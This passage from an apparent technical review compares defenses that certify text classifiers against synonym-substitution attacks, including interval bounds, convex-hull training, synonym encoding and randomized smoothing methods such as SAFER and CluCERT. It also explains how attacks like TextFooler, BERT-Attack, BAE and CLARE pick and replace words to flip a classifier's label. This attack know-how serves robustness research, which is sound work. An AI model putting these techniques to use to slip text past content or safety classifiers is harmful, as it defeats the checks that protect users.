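EIBC combined with IBP training raised certified accuracy from 76.73% to 84.78% on IMDB, from 88.72% to 93.66% on Yelp reviews, and from 69.15% to 76.95% on SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts. Accuracy on 1,000 IMDB reviews was 86.1% under the genetic attack, the only attack tested.

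The eight-point gain on IMDB is between two networks that Wang and colleagues trained themselves, so it is more informative than a comparison with the 2019 result. Their table gives 67.83% for the original convolutional network, not 74.2%. The difference is probably due to the language-model filter, which they do not mention when describing the lists.

Wang and colleagues also trained networks on a random part of each substitution list and then computed certificates for the complete list. The certified accuracy of plain IBP fell quickly as the part got smaller. A network with EIBC vectors and otherwise normal training was more stable. This suggests that training the vectors moves some synonyms closer together even if the training lists don't pair them.

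EIBC doesn't remove IBP's main practical limitation. Bounds on attention layers are so loose that Wang and colleagues could not extend the combined method to BERT. Their certificates are for small convolutional networks.

### Bounding the derivatives

A network's response to a changed word also depends on how steeply its outputs vary with its inputs. Bouri and Saoud train networks to keep this slope small. For a function $F$ with several inputs and outputs, a growth bound matrix $M$ satisfies

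$$\left| \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x) \right| \le M_{ij} \quad \text{for every input } x .$$

If substitutions change each input $j$ by $\delta_j$, output $i$ can change by at most $\sum_j M_{ij} |\delta_j|$. In the example above, both derivatives are 1. The largest changes on the list are 0.3 for "best" and 0.1 for "film", so the score can fall by at most 0.4, from 0.6 to 0.2. IBP gives the same lowest score because the classifier is linear.

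Bouri and Saoud add the sum of all the entries of $M$ to the training loss. This penalty doesn't use the synonym list. The list would matter only in a final step that computes the largest $\delta$ for a text and checks that the resulting change is too small to alter the label. But they report only clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, which don't require this step. The "84.3% certified robust accuracy" in their introduction matches their network's accuracy under one of the attacks.

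They used four attacks, all of which take substitutes from fixed resources rather than from a masked language model. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) replaces the most influential words with WordNet synonyms. The genetic attack and TextFooler use counter-fitted vectors, and PSO (particle swarm optimization) uses HowNet, a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning.

On IMDB, their convolutional network had 76.3% accuracy under PWWS, 76.6% under the genetic attack and 84.3% under PSO. An IBP-trained network had 75.9%, 76.0% and 75.9%. With 1,000 reviews, differences of about half a point are well within sampling error, so only the PSO result shows a clear gain in robustness. Their network also had higher clean accuracy, at 90.2% against 81.7%. The method is much faster for LSTMs, taking 25 seconds per pass through the data, compared with almost five minutes for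 IBP. With BERT, it had 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler on 500 reviews.

The successor from 2026, S-GBT, also penalizes the second derivatives, which describe how quickly the slope changes. Bouri and colleagues collect upper limits on them in a tensor $T$ and prove that

$$|F_i(x') - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j,k} T_{ijk} |\delta_j||\delta_k| .$$

They describe the resulting certificates as tighter, but this inequality can't be tighter than the one from 2025. The first sum is already a valid bound, since $M$ bounds the slope everywhere, and the second sum can only add to it. A second-order bound could be an improvement if its first term used the slope at $x$ instead of the worst slope anywhere. Penalizing curvature may still make a network more robust in practice, but this proposition does not show that.

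Another reason the formula isn't a certificate for LSTMs is that Bouri and colleagues compute the bound only for the last step in each reading direction. A changed word in the middle of a review affects that step through the network's memory, so a certificate would need to account for the change's effect on all the steps in between.

The reported results are much better than those of 2025, at least partly because they cover only texts that the network labeled correctly before the attack, whereas the 2025 results cover randomly sampled texts. Multiplying the new figures by clean accuracy makes the two methods roughly comparable, and the table does this for the genetic attack.

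| Data and network | Growth bound matrix (%) | S-GBT, as reported (%) | S-GBT, clean accuracy (%) | S-GBT, share of all texts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 76.6 | 83.0 | 79.4 | 65.9 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 77.8 | 85.6 | 88.4 | 75.7 |
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | 66.1 | 89.0 | 63.3 | 56.3 |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 67.0 | 87.5 | 66.4 | 58.1 |

After this correction, the older method is ahead in all four cases. The same is true under PWWS and PSO, the other two attacks that Bouri and colleagues ran. The reported improvement of up to 23.4 percentage points therefore probably comes from the change in measurement.

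### Training inside the convex hull

The box is wasteful because it ignores how the listed vectors lie relative to one another. The smallest convex region that contains them is their convex hull, which consists of all their weighted averages:

$$\sum_{j} w_j\, \phi(s_j), \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1,$$

where $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the words on the list. In two dimensions, the hull of three points is a triangle and the box is the rectangle around it. The difference grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Nine points span at most eight dimensions, but the box around them can extend in all 300 and have $2^{300}$ corners. Dong and colleagues argue that this unneeded space makes training harder than it has to be.

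Certified methods use the box because no known method efficiently propagates a convex hull through a deep network. ASCC (adversarial sparse convex combination), by Dong and colleagues, instead searches the hull for the point with the highest loss and trains on it. This is adversarial training and gives no certificate. ASCC computes the weights $w_j$ as a softmax over unconstrained numbers, so a gradient search can change those numbers in any direction without leaving the hull.

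Most points in the hull are mixtures of several words, which no attacker can type. During the search, ASCC therefore subtracts a penalty based on the entropy of the weights from the loss. Entropy is zero when one word has all the weight and grows as the weight spreads out, so the penalty moves the search toward actual words. Under PWWS, the penalty raised the accuracy of a convolutional network from 61.6% to 75.7%. A stronger penalty improved this figure slightly but reduced accuracy under the genetic attack.

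ASCC also adjusts the vectors of all the words in the mixture together. The resulting vectors remain useful in other networks. When Dong and colleagues froze them and trained an LSTM on them normally, its accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% for ordinary GloVe vectors.

Under the genetic attack, an LSTM with full ASCC training reached 79.0% accuracy, far above the 64.7% of an IBP-trained LSTM. The figures for convolutional networks were much closer, at 78.2% and 75.0%. The IBP-trained convolutional network had certificates for 74.2% of the reviews, so a stronger attack could lower its accuracy only slightly. The ASCC-trained one had no certificates, and a stronger attack might lower its accuracy much further, so it isn't clear which of the two is more robust.

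Convex-hull training works with any network whose first layer looks up word vectors, including BERT. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, it raised BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but lowered its clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%, below that of their small convolutional network.

Dirichlet neighborhood ensemble (DNE), the method of Zhou and colleagues, begins with random points in the hull. It draws their weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. A setting of the distribution controls how close the mixtures are to single words. A gradient search then moves each point toward higher loss, and the network trains on the points along the way. To classify a new text, DNE draws 16 random mixtures and averages the network's predictions, giving more weight to the confident ones. This resembles randomized smoothing, but unlike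 SAFER, DNE does not compute a certificate.

When an attacker replaces "film" with "picture", the classifier receives only the new word, so its averaging step mixes "picture" with the synonyms of "picture", some of which aren't on the list for "film". Training only on the hull around "film" might not cover these mixtures. DNE therefore trains on a larger hull that also includes the synonyms of each synonym, at less than half the weight. When Zhou and colleagues left out this extension, accuracy under the unfiltered genetic attack fell from 75.4% to 30.4%, although clean accuracy was almost the same.

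With its best settings, DNE kept more clean accuracy than IBP. Its convolutional network was 87.9% accurate on unaltered IMDB reviews, 81.2% under the filtered genetic attack and 76.5% under the unfiltered one, compared with 79.6%, 75.0% and 70.9% for IBP. The ASCC and DNE results in this section come from attacks that used the defenders' own lists, so they don't measure robustness to other substitutes.

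### One code for several synonyms

Another way to use the list is to remove the differences between synonyms before the text reaches the network. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the synonym encoding method (SEM), which groups words less drastically than the grouping that merges "good" with "bad".

SEM goes through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the least frequent. For each word that doesn't have a code yet, it finds up to ten neighbors within a distance of 0.5 in a counter-fitted space. If any of these neighbors has a code, the word takes the code of the closest one. Otherwise, the word becomes its own code. SEM then gives the same code to all the word's neighbors that still lack one. The classifier trains on the encoded texts in the normal way, with no changes to its architecture.

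This procedure can split a long chain of synonyms. For example, in a chain of four words, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each word is a neighbor of the next. If $a$ and $d$ are the most frequent, $a$ shares its code with $b$, and $d$ shares its code with $c$. This keeps $a$ and $d$ separate, which is desirable if they are opposites. But $b$ and $c$ are listed synonyms with different codes, so an attacker can still change the classifier's input by swapping them. If SEM processed $a$ first and then $c$, all four words would get the same code.

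SEM therefore guarantees less than full grouping does. Its guarantee holds for a review only if every word in it has the same code as all its listed substitutes. SEM was also much less robust when it processed words in random order, but for convolutional networks and LSTMs it was enough to sort the 5,000 most frequent words and leave the rest in random order.

Wang and colleagues tested SEM with three attacks on samples of 200 texts. On IMDB, their convolutional network with SEM had 86.8% clean accuracy, compared with 78.6% for IBP. The SEM network's accuracy was 71.8% under the genetic attack, 71.1% under PWWS and 66.4% under a greedy search that picks the most damaging synonym at each step. IBP's accuracy under the same attacks was 71.5%, 72.5% and 72.5%. In later experiments by Bouri and Saoud, a convolutional network with SEM had a lower accuracy under the genetic attack, 63.5% on 1,000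 reviews.

SEM was most effective with BERT, whose accuracy was 89.5% on unaltered reviews and 89.3% under each of the three attacks. SEM uses the same encoder for every network, so its greater effectiveness with BERT must depend on how BERT responds to substitutions that still change a code, or on details of the attacks.

Merging synonyms removes small differences in meaning. To estimate how much this matters, Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in news articles with random words from the dictionary, and a normally trained classifier lost only 2.4% of its accuracy. But that classifier sorted articles into four topics, and many words in an article indicate its topic. The sentiment of a review can depend on one adjective, so the result on news articles is weak evidence of how much merging synonyms would reduce accuracy on reviews.

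## How does randomized smoothing certify a synonym list?

Randomized smoothing avoids the looseness of interval bounds in networks like BERT by treating the network as a black box. The defender makes many copies of a text, replaces words in each at random, classifies the copies and takes a vote. If an attacker swaps a word for a close synonym, most of the random copies could just as well have come from the original text, so the vote can't change much. In 2020, Ye and colleagues turned this idea into a certificate with SAFER. Later methods use other kinds of randomness and certify different sets of texts.

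### Two sets of words

For each word $w$, SAFER uses a substitution list $S(w)$, which limits the attacker, and a sampling set $P(w)$, from which the defender draws random replacements.

Ye and colleagues build the sampling set $P(w)$ from a group containing $w$ and every word that can be reached from it through a chain of synonyms. If the group has at most $K$ words (100 by default), $P(w)$ is the whole group. Otherwise, $P(w)$ is the $K$ words in the group that are most similar to $w$. A word without synonyms is alone in its group, so its sampling set contains only the word itself.

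For a text $x$ with the words $x_1, \dots, x_L$, SAFER draws each word of a random copy $Z$ from $P(x_i)$, giving every member of the set the same probability. The vote share of the label $c$ is

$$g(x,c) = \Pr\big[f(Z) = c\big],$$

where $f$ is the underlying network. The smoothed classifier returns the label with the largest vote share. SAFER's certificates apply to this smoothed classifier and not to $f$ itself. Because $f$ has to cope with random substitutions, Ye and colleagues also train it on randomly altered texts. With BERT, they adjust only the top layer.

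### From overlap to a bound

When an attacker replaces $w$ with $w'$, the defender sees only the new text and therefore draws from $P(w')$ instead of $P(w)$. The effect on the vote depends on how many words the two sets share. Ye and colleagues define the overlap of a word as the worst case over its list:

$$q(w) = \min_{w' \in S(w)} \frac{|P(w) \cap P(w')|}{|P(w)|}.$$

Their theorem requires $P(w)$ and $P(w')$ to be the same size. The construction guarantees this because synonyms always belong to the same group.

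A random copy of the original text could also be a random copy of the altered one only if each of its words is in both sampling sets. The share of such copies is the product of the overlaps. If the attacker may replace every word, the remaining share is at most

$$q_X = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{L} q(x_i).$$

Ye and colleagues prove that no listed substitutions can change the vote share of any label by more than $q_X$. The shared copies are equally probable for both texts, and $f$ always assigns the same label to the same words, so these copies contribute equally to both votes. The vote shares can differ only because of the other copies. In the worst case, $f$ assigns the correct label $y$ to all of these copies for the original text and to none of them for the altered one.

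The correct label can thus lose $q_X$ while the runner-up, $y_B$, gains $q_X$. SAFER certifies the text if the gap is large enough to absorb both changes:

$$g(x,y) - g(x,y_B) > 2\,q_X.$$

In the "best film" example, if the overlaps are 0.9 for "best" and 0.95 for "film", their product is 0.855, so $q_X = 0.145$. If 80% of the random copies get the label "positive" and 20% get "negative", the gap is 0.6, well above the required $2q_X = 0.29$. "Positive" would keep at least 65.5% of the vote under any combination of listed substitutes, so the combinations don't need to be checked one by one.

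There are too many possible copies to classify them all, so Ye and colleagues estimate the vote shares from 5,000 random copies and subtract a margin for sampling error. With two labels and a 1% error rate, the margin is about 0.046, and the example still passes. SAFER's test has at most a 1% chance of passing a text that doesn't meet the condition. Certificates from interval bounds don't have this risk.

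### The cost of treating the network as a black box

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends smoothing to safety filters that judge a text and an image together. It describes the worst case for text as a knapsack problem, in which one chooses items to fill a fixed capacity while keeping a second total as low as possible. In the example, the task is to design a network that labels 80% of the original text's copies "positive" but as few of the altered text's copies as possible. The best choice is to start with the 14.5% of the original's copies that the altered text can't produce. The other 65.5% have to come from shared copies, which count equally in both votes, so the altered text's lowest possible vote share is 65.5%, as in the theorem.

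Ye and colleagues also prove that their bound is tight, meaning that for any pair of vote shares, some network reaches the worst case. The vote shares alone can't rule out that the defender is using that network, so only information about the network's internals could improve the bound.

This makes the condition strict for long texts. The gap between two vote shares can't exceed 1, so the product of the overlaps must be above 0.5 even if the vote is unanimous. When $K = 100$, two different sampling sets of full size share at most 99 words, so their overlap is at most 0.99. After allowing for sampling error, a text in a two-label task can be certified only if at most 64 of its words have an imperfect overlap, because $0.99^{65}$ is too small. Dong and colleagues, who used different lists, estimated that an average IMDB review has about 108 replaceable words.

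SAFER's success on long reviews must therefore depend on words with an overlap of exactly 1. These are mainly words from groups small enough for every member to have the same sampling set. For these words, SAFER amounts to grouping, because swapping one synonym for another doesn't change the smoothed classifier's output.

### One unlisted word

Now suppose the attacker replaces "best" with "first", and the sampling sets of these two words share no words. The overlap is 0, so the whole product is 0 and $q_X = 1$. The bound then shows only that the vote share of "positive" lies between 0 and 1. The label may well stay the same, but the proof no longer guarantees it. One such replacement has this effect even in a review of several hundred words.

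The overlap is always 0 when the substitute comes from a different group. This applies to every replacement for a word with no listed synonyms.

The sampling set of an unlisted substitute from the same group may still partly overlap with that of "best". If the two sets share 80 of 100 words, the product is $0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.76$ and $q_X$ is 0.24. The gap of 0.6 is still large enough that the defender could certify this substitute too. SAFER's proof can therefore cover some unlisted words, but only those that a chain of listed synonyms can reach.

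Ye and colleagues named the "out-of-list attack" as a subject for future work and mentioned a naive remedy, adding a token for unknown words to every synonym list. This would not help much without a new way of building the sampling sets. The token's sampling set would have to overlap heavily with that of every word in the vocabulary, so the sampling sets of unrelated words would also overlap. Random copies drawn from such sets would preserve little of the original text.

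### SAFER's results

SAFER with BERT reached 87.35% certified accuracy on 1,250 IMDB reviews against an attacker who may replace every word with any of its listed synonyms. Ye and colleagues infer that accuracy under TextFooler must be at least as high, which is true only if TextFooler chooses substitutes only from their lists.

For convolutional networks, SAFER's advantage over interval bounds was small. It certified 81.16% of the reviews, compared with 79.74% for the method of Jia and colleagues and 78.74% for that of Huang and colleagues. The gap between SAFER and the method of Jia and colleagues is about 18 reviews. Jia and colleagues had reported a lower figure for their method, 74.2%, but Ye and colleagues used different lists, so the two numbers describe different guarantees. On Amazon reviews, which have five possible labels, SAFER clearly improved on the two older methods, certifying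 24.92% against 14.00% and 12.36%, but three quarters of the reviews still had no certificate.

The size of the sampling set has a large effect. Ye and colleagues varied $K$ for the convolutional network on IMDB:

| $K$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 | 22.89 |
| 50 | 88.48 | 77.32 | 11.16 |
| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 | 6.93 |
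| 250 | 84.83 | 79.98 | 4.85 |
| 1,000 | 67.54 | 65.13 | 2.41 |

With small sampling sets, the random copies stay close to the original and the network classifies them well, but the sets of neighboring words overlap less, so many correct answers are not certified. With large sets, almost every correct answer is certified, but the copies lose so much of the original meaning that the network gets fewer answers right. At $K = 1{,}000$, clean accuracy is even lower than the 71.3% that Dong and colleagues measured for a classifier with fully merged synonym groups.

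### WordDP

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*, replaced the overlap calculation with an idea from data protection. A randomized computation on a database is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if changing one record multiplies the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Their method, WordDP, treats a text as the database and its words as the records. It averages the network's scores over random copies of the text. If listed substitutions can change each average score by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, the label $y$ is safe whenever

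$$\text{score}_y(x) > e^{2\varepsilon} \max_{c \ne y} \text{score}_c(x).$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the required ratio is about 2.7, so scores of 0.8 and 0.2 are enough. For $\varepsilon = 1.5$, it is about 20, and almost no review in the IMDB experiments qualified.

In its theoretical form, WordDP is more likely to draw a random copy if the network's scores for it are close to those for the original text. Computing the exact probabilities would require classifying every possible copy, so WordDP instead draws copies uniformly and weights their scores afterwards. It took 6.25 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 230 seconds for SAFER.

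WordDP's certificates are meant to cover every text in which the attacker has replaced up to $L$ words with listed synonyms, where $L$ is a limit the defender chooses. But the proof assumes that all the words on a synonym list share that same list. Real lists don't satisfy this assumption, as the chains from "good" to "bad" show. SAFER measures the resulting mismatch between lists with its overlaps, while WordDP's condition has no term for it.

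The limit $L$ causes a similar problem even if the lists are identical. Starting from a text with $L$ changed words, the random substitutions can produce copies that differ from the original in more than $L$ words. Such a copy has zero probability when the substitutions start from the original but positive probability when they start from the changed text, and no factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ can bound that increase.

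Wang and colleagues also attacked certified texts with PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet, whereas they based their own lists on GloVe vectors. With the best settings, the smoothed classifier still correctly labeled 97.2% of the attacked IMDB reviews but only 71.9% of the attacked articles from AG News, a collection of news stories on four topics. Accuracy on unaltered texts was close to 100%, so the attack must have caused most of the errors.

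A sound certificate rules out such errors for listed substitutes, so either many of the WordNet substitutes were not on the GloVe-based lists or some of the certificates were wrong. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment can't separate them.

### Text-CRS

SAFER draws every word in a sampling set with the same probability. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) considered this unrealistic because some synonyms are much closer than others. In their example, "excellent" is more similar to "good" than "admirable" is. Text-CRS ranks each word's synonyms by similarity and lowers the probability by a constant factor with each rank.

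The certificate then has a radius measured in ranks. Replacing a word with its closest synonym uses up one unit, and replacing it with its fourth-closest uses up four. If the top label has the vote share $p_A$ and the runner-up has $p_B$, the radius is

$$\max\left\{ \frac{1}{2\epsilon}\log\frac{p_A}{p_B},\; -\frac{1}{\epsilon}\log(1 - p_A + p_B) \right\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the steepness of the staircase. At the medium noise setting, $\epsilon = 0.05$, and vote shares of 0.8 and 0.2 give a radius of about 18. This covers 18 replacements with the closest synonym, or four with the fourth-closest. Zhang and colleagues explain that a radius of 200 would allow each word in a 50-word text to change to any of its four closest synonyms. For an IMDB review of average length, which they put at 215 words, the same radius wouldn't cover replacing every word with even its closest synonym.

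Zhang and colleagues compared Text-CRS with SAFER in 18 combinations of data, network and noise level, using the same synonym sets. Text-CRS had the higher certified accuracy in 17 of them. With BERT on IMDB and low noise, it reached 89.6%, compared with 86.4% for SAFER. However, they give no radius for Text-CRS in this comparison, and the method's certified accuracy falls as the required radius grows. If the percentages include every text with a radius above zero, many of the Text-CRS certificates cover far fewer variants than SAFER's do.

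The theorem also treats a word's synonyms as points on a line, so that substituting one shifts the whole staircase distribution along the line. But the ranked synonyms of "excellent" are not those of "good" shifted by one place. As with WordDP, the mathematics does not account for this mismatch between the lists of neighboring words.

Text-CRS was the first method to certify classifiers against reordered, inserted and deleted words as well. It uses a different kind of randomness for each. For reordering, it shuffles words within groups, and the radius limits the total distance the words move. For deletion, it removes words at random, and the radius limits the number of deleted words. For insertion, it shuffles the text and adds Gaussian noise to the word vectors.

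The radius for insertions is a distance between word vectors, so it doesn't depend on a synonym list and may cover unlisted words. In practice, it covers only some insertions. For an LSTM with a radius of 0.2, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the certificate covers about 7% of random insertions chosen from the three closest words. For BERT with a radius of 2, the estimates are about 53% for the five closest words and 11% for the 50 closest.

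They also report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% against five published attacks, 64 points more than SAFER, mostly because they count SAFER as 0% for the four attacks that insert, delete or reorder words. The attacked texts had fooled ordinary networks, not the smoothed ones, and each certificate is for the attacked text. The certificate shows that the smoothed classifier labels that text correctly and keeps the label under small further changes, but not that a certificate for the original text would have covered the attack.

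### Text-RS

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*, applied Gaussian noise to substitutions. Their method, Text-RS, adds noise with the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ to the vector of the $i$-th word. A single substitution can't change the label if it moves that vector by less than

$$r = \frac{\sigma_i}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

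where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard bell curve. With vote shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the radius is about $0.84\,\sigma_i$. If the attacker may replace $d$ words, the noise for each one must be $\sqrt{d}$ times as large. Protecting a text against 100 substitutions therefore takes ten times as much noise per word as protecting it against one.

In principle, this certifies a ball around each word vector and covers every word inside it, listed or not, but training makes unlisted synonyms less likely to fall inside. Like EIBC, Text-RS pulls each word toward its listed synonyms (in Text-RS, the five closest) and pushes it away from randomly chosen other words, which can include true synonyms missing from the list.

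The theorem also requires the same noise before and after the substitution, but Text-RS learns a different noise level for each word. Replacing a word therefore changes the noise level, and the proof doesn't cover this case.

Zhang and colleagues report accuracy under attack instead of certified accuracy. On IMDB, their convolutional network had 82.3% accuracy under the genetic attack, 81.8% under PWWS and 80.6% under PSO, all of which use fixed synonym resources. They tested BERT against three attacks that take words from a masked language model. Its accuracy was 91.2% on unaltered reviews, 40.5% under BAE, 38.3% under BERT-Attack and 37.8% under CLARE. Without a defense, BERT's accuracy under these attacks was between 7% and 13%, so Text-RS helped considerably. The networks differ as well as the attacks, so the lower figures for BERT can't be attributed entirely to the contextual substitutes.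 Still, BERT with Text-RS mislabeled most of the attacked reviews, so it can't have had valid certificates covering those attacks.

### CluCERT

CluCERT, which Wang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, applies smoothing to large language models that the defender can only query. A language model first ranks the text's words by importance and drops the least important ones. CluCERT then keeps a random selection of the remaining words and replaces the others with synonyms from WordNet and from embedding neighbors. It groups the resulting copies by meaning, keeps only the largest group, and takes a vote among the language model's outputs for those copies.

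The certificate is for a number of changed words, $d$, and the changes can be to any word at all. If the shortened text has $n$ words and CluCERT keeps $s$ of them, the probability that at least one changed word is among those kept is at most

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}.$$

For $n = 10$ and $s = 3$, $\Delta$ is 0.3 for one changed word and 0.53 for two. Wang and colleagues multiply $\Delta$ by a factor $\gamma$, the highest probability that the answer changes when a changed word is among those kept. With two labels, the vote share must stay above 0.5 after subtracting $\gamma\Delta$. If the vote share and $\gamma$ are both 0.8, the result is 0.56 for one changed word and 0.37 for two, so the certified radius is one word.

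The proof assumes that the original and altered texts lead to the same random copy when none of the kept words has changed. This is true for methods that hide the other words, but CluCERT looks up synonyms of the words it replaces. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a language model's judgment of an airline's response went from positive to mixed when "polite" replaced "thoughtful". The two words have different synonyms, so the random copies can differ even when CluCERT replaces the changed word.

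There are two further gaps. Wang and colleagues use the vote share as an estimate of $\gamma$, which requires an assumption about independence and doesn't give an upper limit. They also calculate the radius for the shortened text, although a change to the full text could affect which words the language model keeps. CluCERT's radii are therefore better understood as estimates of robustness than as proofs.

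With ChatGPT-3.5, the average radius was 1.58 words for short film-review excerpts, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Without the grouping step, the radii were slightly smaller, at 1.51, 3.38 and 1.05. A certificate for arbitrary words isn't always desirable. In a math problem, a certificate that covers any one-word change guarantees the same answer when "three" becomes "five", and that answer would then usually be wrong.

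## How do attacks find substitutes with a masked language model?

A word-substitution attack has to choose which words to replace and what to replace them with. BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE, all from 2020, get their replacement words from a masked language model's predictions for the sentence under attack. Otherwise, they work much like TextFooler, a 2019 attack that looks up its candidates in counter-fitted word vectors.

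### TextFooler

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) assumes an attacker who can send texts to the classifier and see the probability of each label, but knows nothing about the network's weights. Their attack, TextFooler, first deletes each word in turn and measures how much the probability of the correct label falls. It then goes through the words from the largest drop to the smallest, skipping function words such as "the".

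For each word, TextFooler takes up to 50 of its nearest neighbors in a counter-fitted space, all with a cosine similarity to the word above 0.7. It drops neighbors with a different part of speech and those that change the sentence too much. It measures this change by comparing the two versions' vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a network that turns a sentence into a vector. If any remaining candidates flip the label, TextFooler picks the one among them with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability the most and moves on to the next word.

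The ranking step makes a large difference. On single sentences from film reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy was still 68.3%.

TextFooler uses the same kind of vectors as the defenders but searches a wider neighborhood around each word. If a word has 50 neighbors within TextFooler's limit, a defender's list of eight omits at least 42 of them, even when both use identical vectors. TextFooler can therefore find substitutes outside the list without a language model.

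It can't adapt its candidates to the sentence. A word gets the same candidates wherever it occurs, and the filters can only remove some of them. Jin and colleagues found that "One man shows the ransom money to the other" had become "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Testify" is close to one sense of "show", but not the sense used here.

### BERT-Attack step by step

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, used one copy of BERT to attack another that they had trained as a classifier. The attack begins by ranking the words. Let $o_y(S)$ be the classifier's output score for the correct label $y$ on the sentence $S$, and let $S_{\setminus w_i}$ be the same sentence with a mask in place of the word $w_i$. The importance of the word is

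$$I_{w_i} = o_y(S) - o_y(S_{\setminus w_i}).$$

The attack tries to replace only a set percentage of the words, those with the highest importance. In the "best film" example, the score was 0.6. If a mask adds 0 to the score, masking "best" lowers it to −0.3 and masking "film" lowers it to 0.5. The importances are therefore 0.9 and 0.1, so the attack starts with "best".

Next, the attacker's BERT processes the whole sentence once, with no masks, and ranks its vocabulary for every position. The attack takes the top $K$ entries at each position as candidates. BERT can make predictions for unmasked words because its training masks most, but not all, of the words selected for prediction.

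Li, Ma and colleagues left the word visible for two reasons. Masking would require a separate pass for each word, and it would remove information about the word's meaning. If the input is "I like the ___", "dog" fits as well as "cat", even if the original word was "cat". When "cat" is left in the input, BERT's predictions lean toward words related to it. But BERT's training objective doesn't specifically reward synonyms, so the predictions can still include "dog", which is closely related to "cat" because both are pets.

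Rare words need an extra step because BERT splits them into pieces. The attack takes the top $K$ predictions for each piece and combines them in every possible way, so a word of $t$ pieces has $K^t$ combinations, or 2,304 for a two-piece word when $K = 48$. The attack then keeps the $K$ combinations that BERT scores as most plausible. It reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews to 5.1% with this step and 7.1% without it.

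The attack then removes function words from the candidates. For sentiment tasks, it also removes antonyms, using a dictionary that Li, Ma and colleagues credit to the work on counter-fitting. It doesn't filter antonyms for news articles or natural language inference. Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that even after filtering, candidates can be antonyms or unrelated to the original word.

The last step is a greedy search. The attack tries each candidate for the most important word and stops if one changes the label. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and goes on to the next word. In the example, the attack succeeds after one replacement if BERT's candidates for "best" include the unlisted word "first".

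TextFooler runs a sentence encoder during the search, but BERT-Attack does not. Li, Ma and colleagues instead discard any finished text whose USE similarity is below a set minimum.

### BAE masks the word

Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, also wanted to avoid substitutes that ignore the context. In "The restaurant service was poor", a synonym lookup may replace "poor" with "broke", whereas "terrible" would suit the sentence. Their attack ranks words by the effect of deleting them, as TextFooler does. It then masks the chosen word and takes BERT's top 50 predictions for the blank as candidate substitutes.

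Because BERT doesn't see the original word, the attack relies on filters to reject words that change the meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that for "the food was good", BERT may predict "bad", which fits the sentence but reverses its meaning. BAE therefore requires a USE similarity of at least 0.8 between the original and altered texts. It also requires a replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word, but "good" and "bad" are both adjectives, so only the similarity score could exclude "bad".

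BAE can also insert words by placing a mask to the left or right of an existing word. It has four modes: replacing only (BAE-R), inserting only (BAE-I), doing one or the other at each position (BAE-R/I), and doing both (BAE-R+I).

According to the original papers, BERT-Attack leaves the word visible when it looks for substitutes, while BAE masks it. Later papers often confuse the two. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) describes BERT-Attack as masking the word and BAE as leaving it visible, and *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) also describes BERT-Attack as masking it. The confusion may come from BERT-Attack's ranking step, which does use masks.

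Whatever the labels, Chiang and Lee measured how much masking matters. They took words from news articles that TextFooler had replaced, generated 30 candidates for each with three methods, and looked them up in WordNet:

| Source of 30 candidates | Synonyms in the right sense | Synonyms in another sense | Antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
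| BERT, word masked | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Leaving the word visible increases the number of synonyms by more than half, but fewer than one in 30 substitutes are synonyms. WordNet is a strict standard, since it omits many words that would be acceptable in a particular sentence. Still, the three methods rank as one would expect from how they work.

### CLARE replaces, inserts and merges

*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced CLARE, which uses a small version of RoBERTa, a masked language model similar to BERT. At each position, CLARE considers replacing the word, inserting a new word after it, or merging it with the next word. To merge two words, it puts one mask in place of both and fills it with a single word. Merging "New York" into "York", for example, in effect deletes "New".

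For a masked text $\tilde{x}$, let $\tilde{x}_z$ be the text with the word $z$ in the blank. The set of candidates is

$$\mathcal{Z} = \{\, z : p_{\mathrm{MLM}}(z \mid \tilde{x}) > k \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{sim}(x, \tilde{x}_z) > \ell \,\},$$

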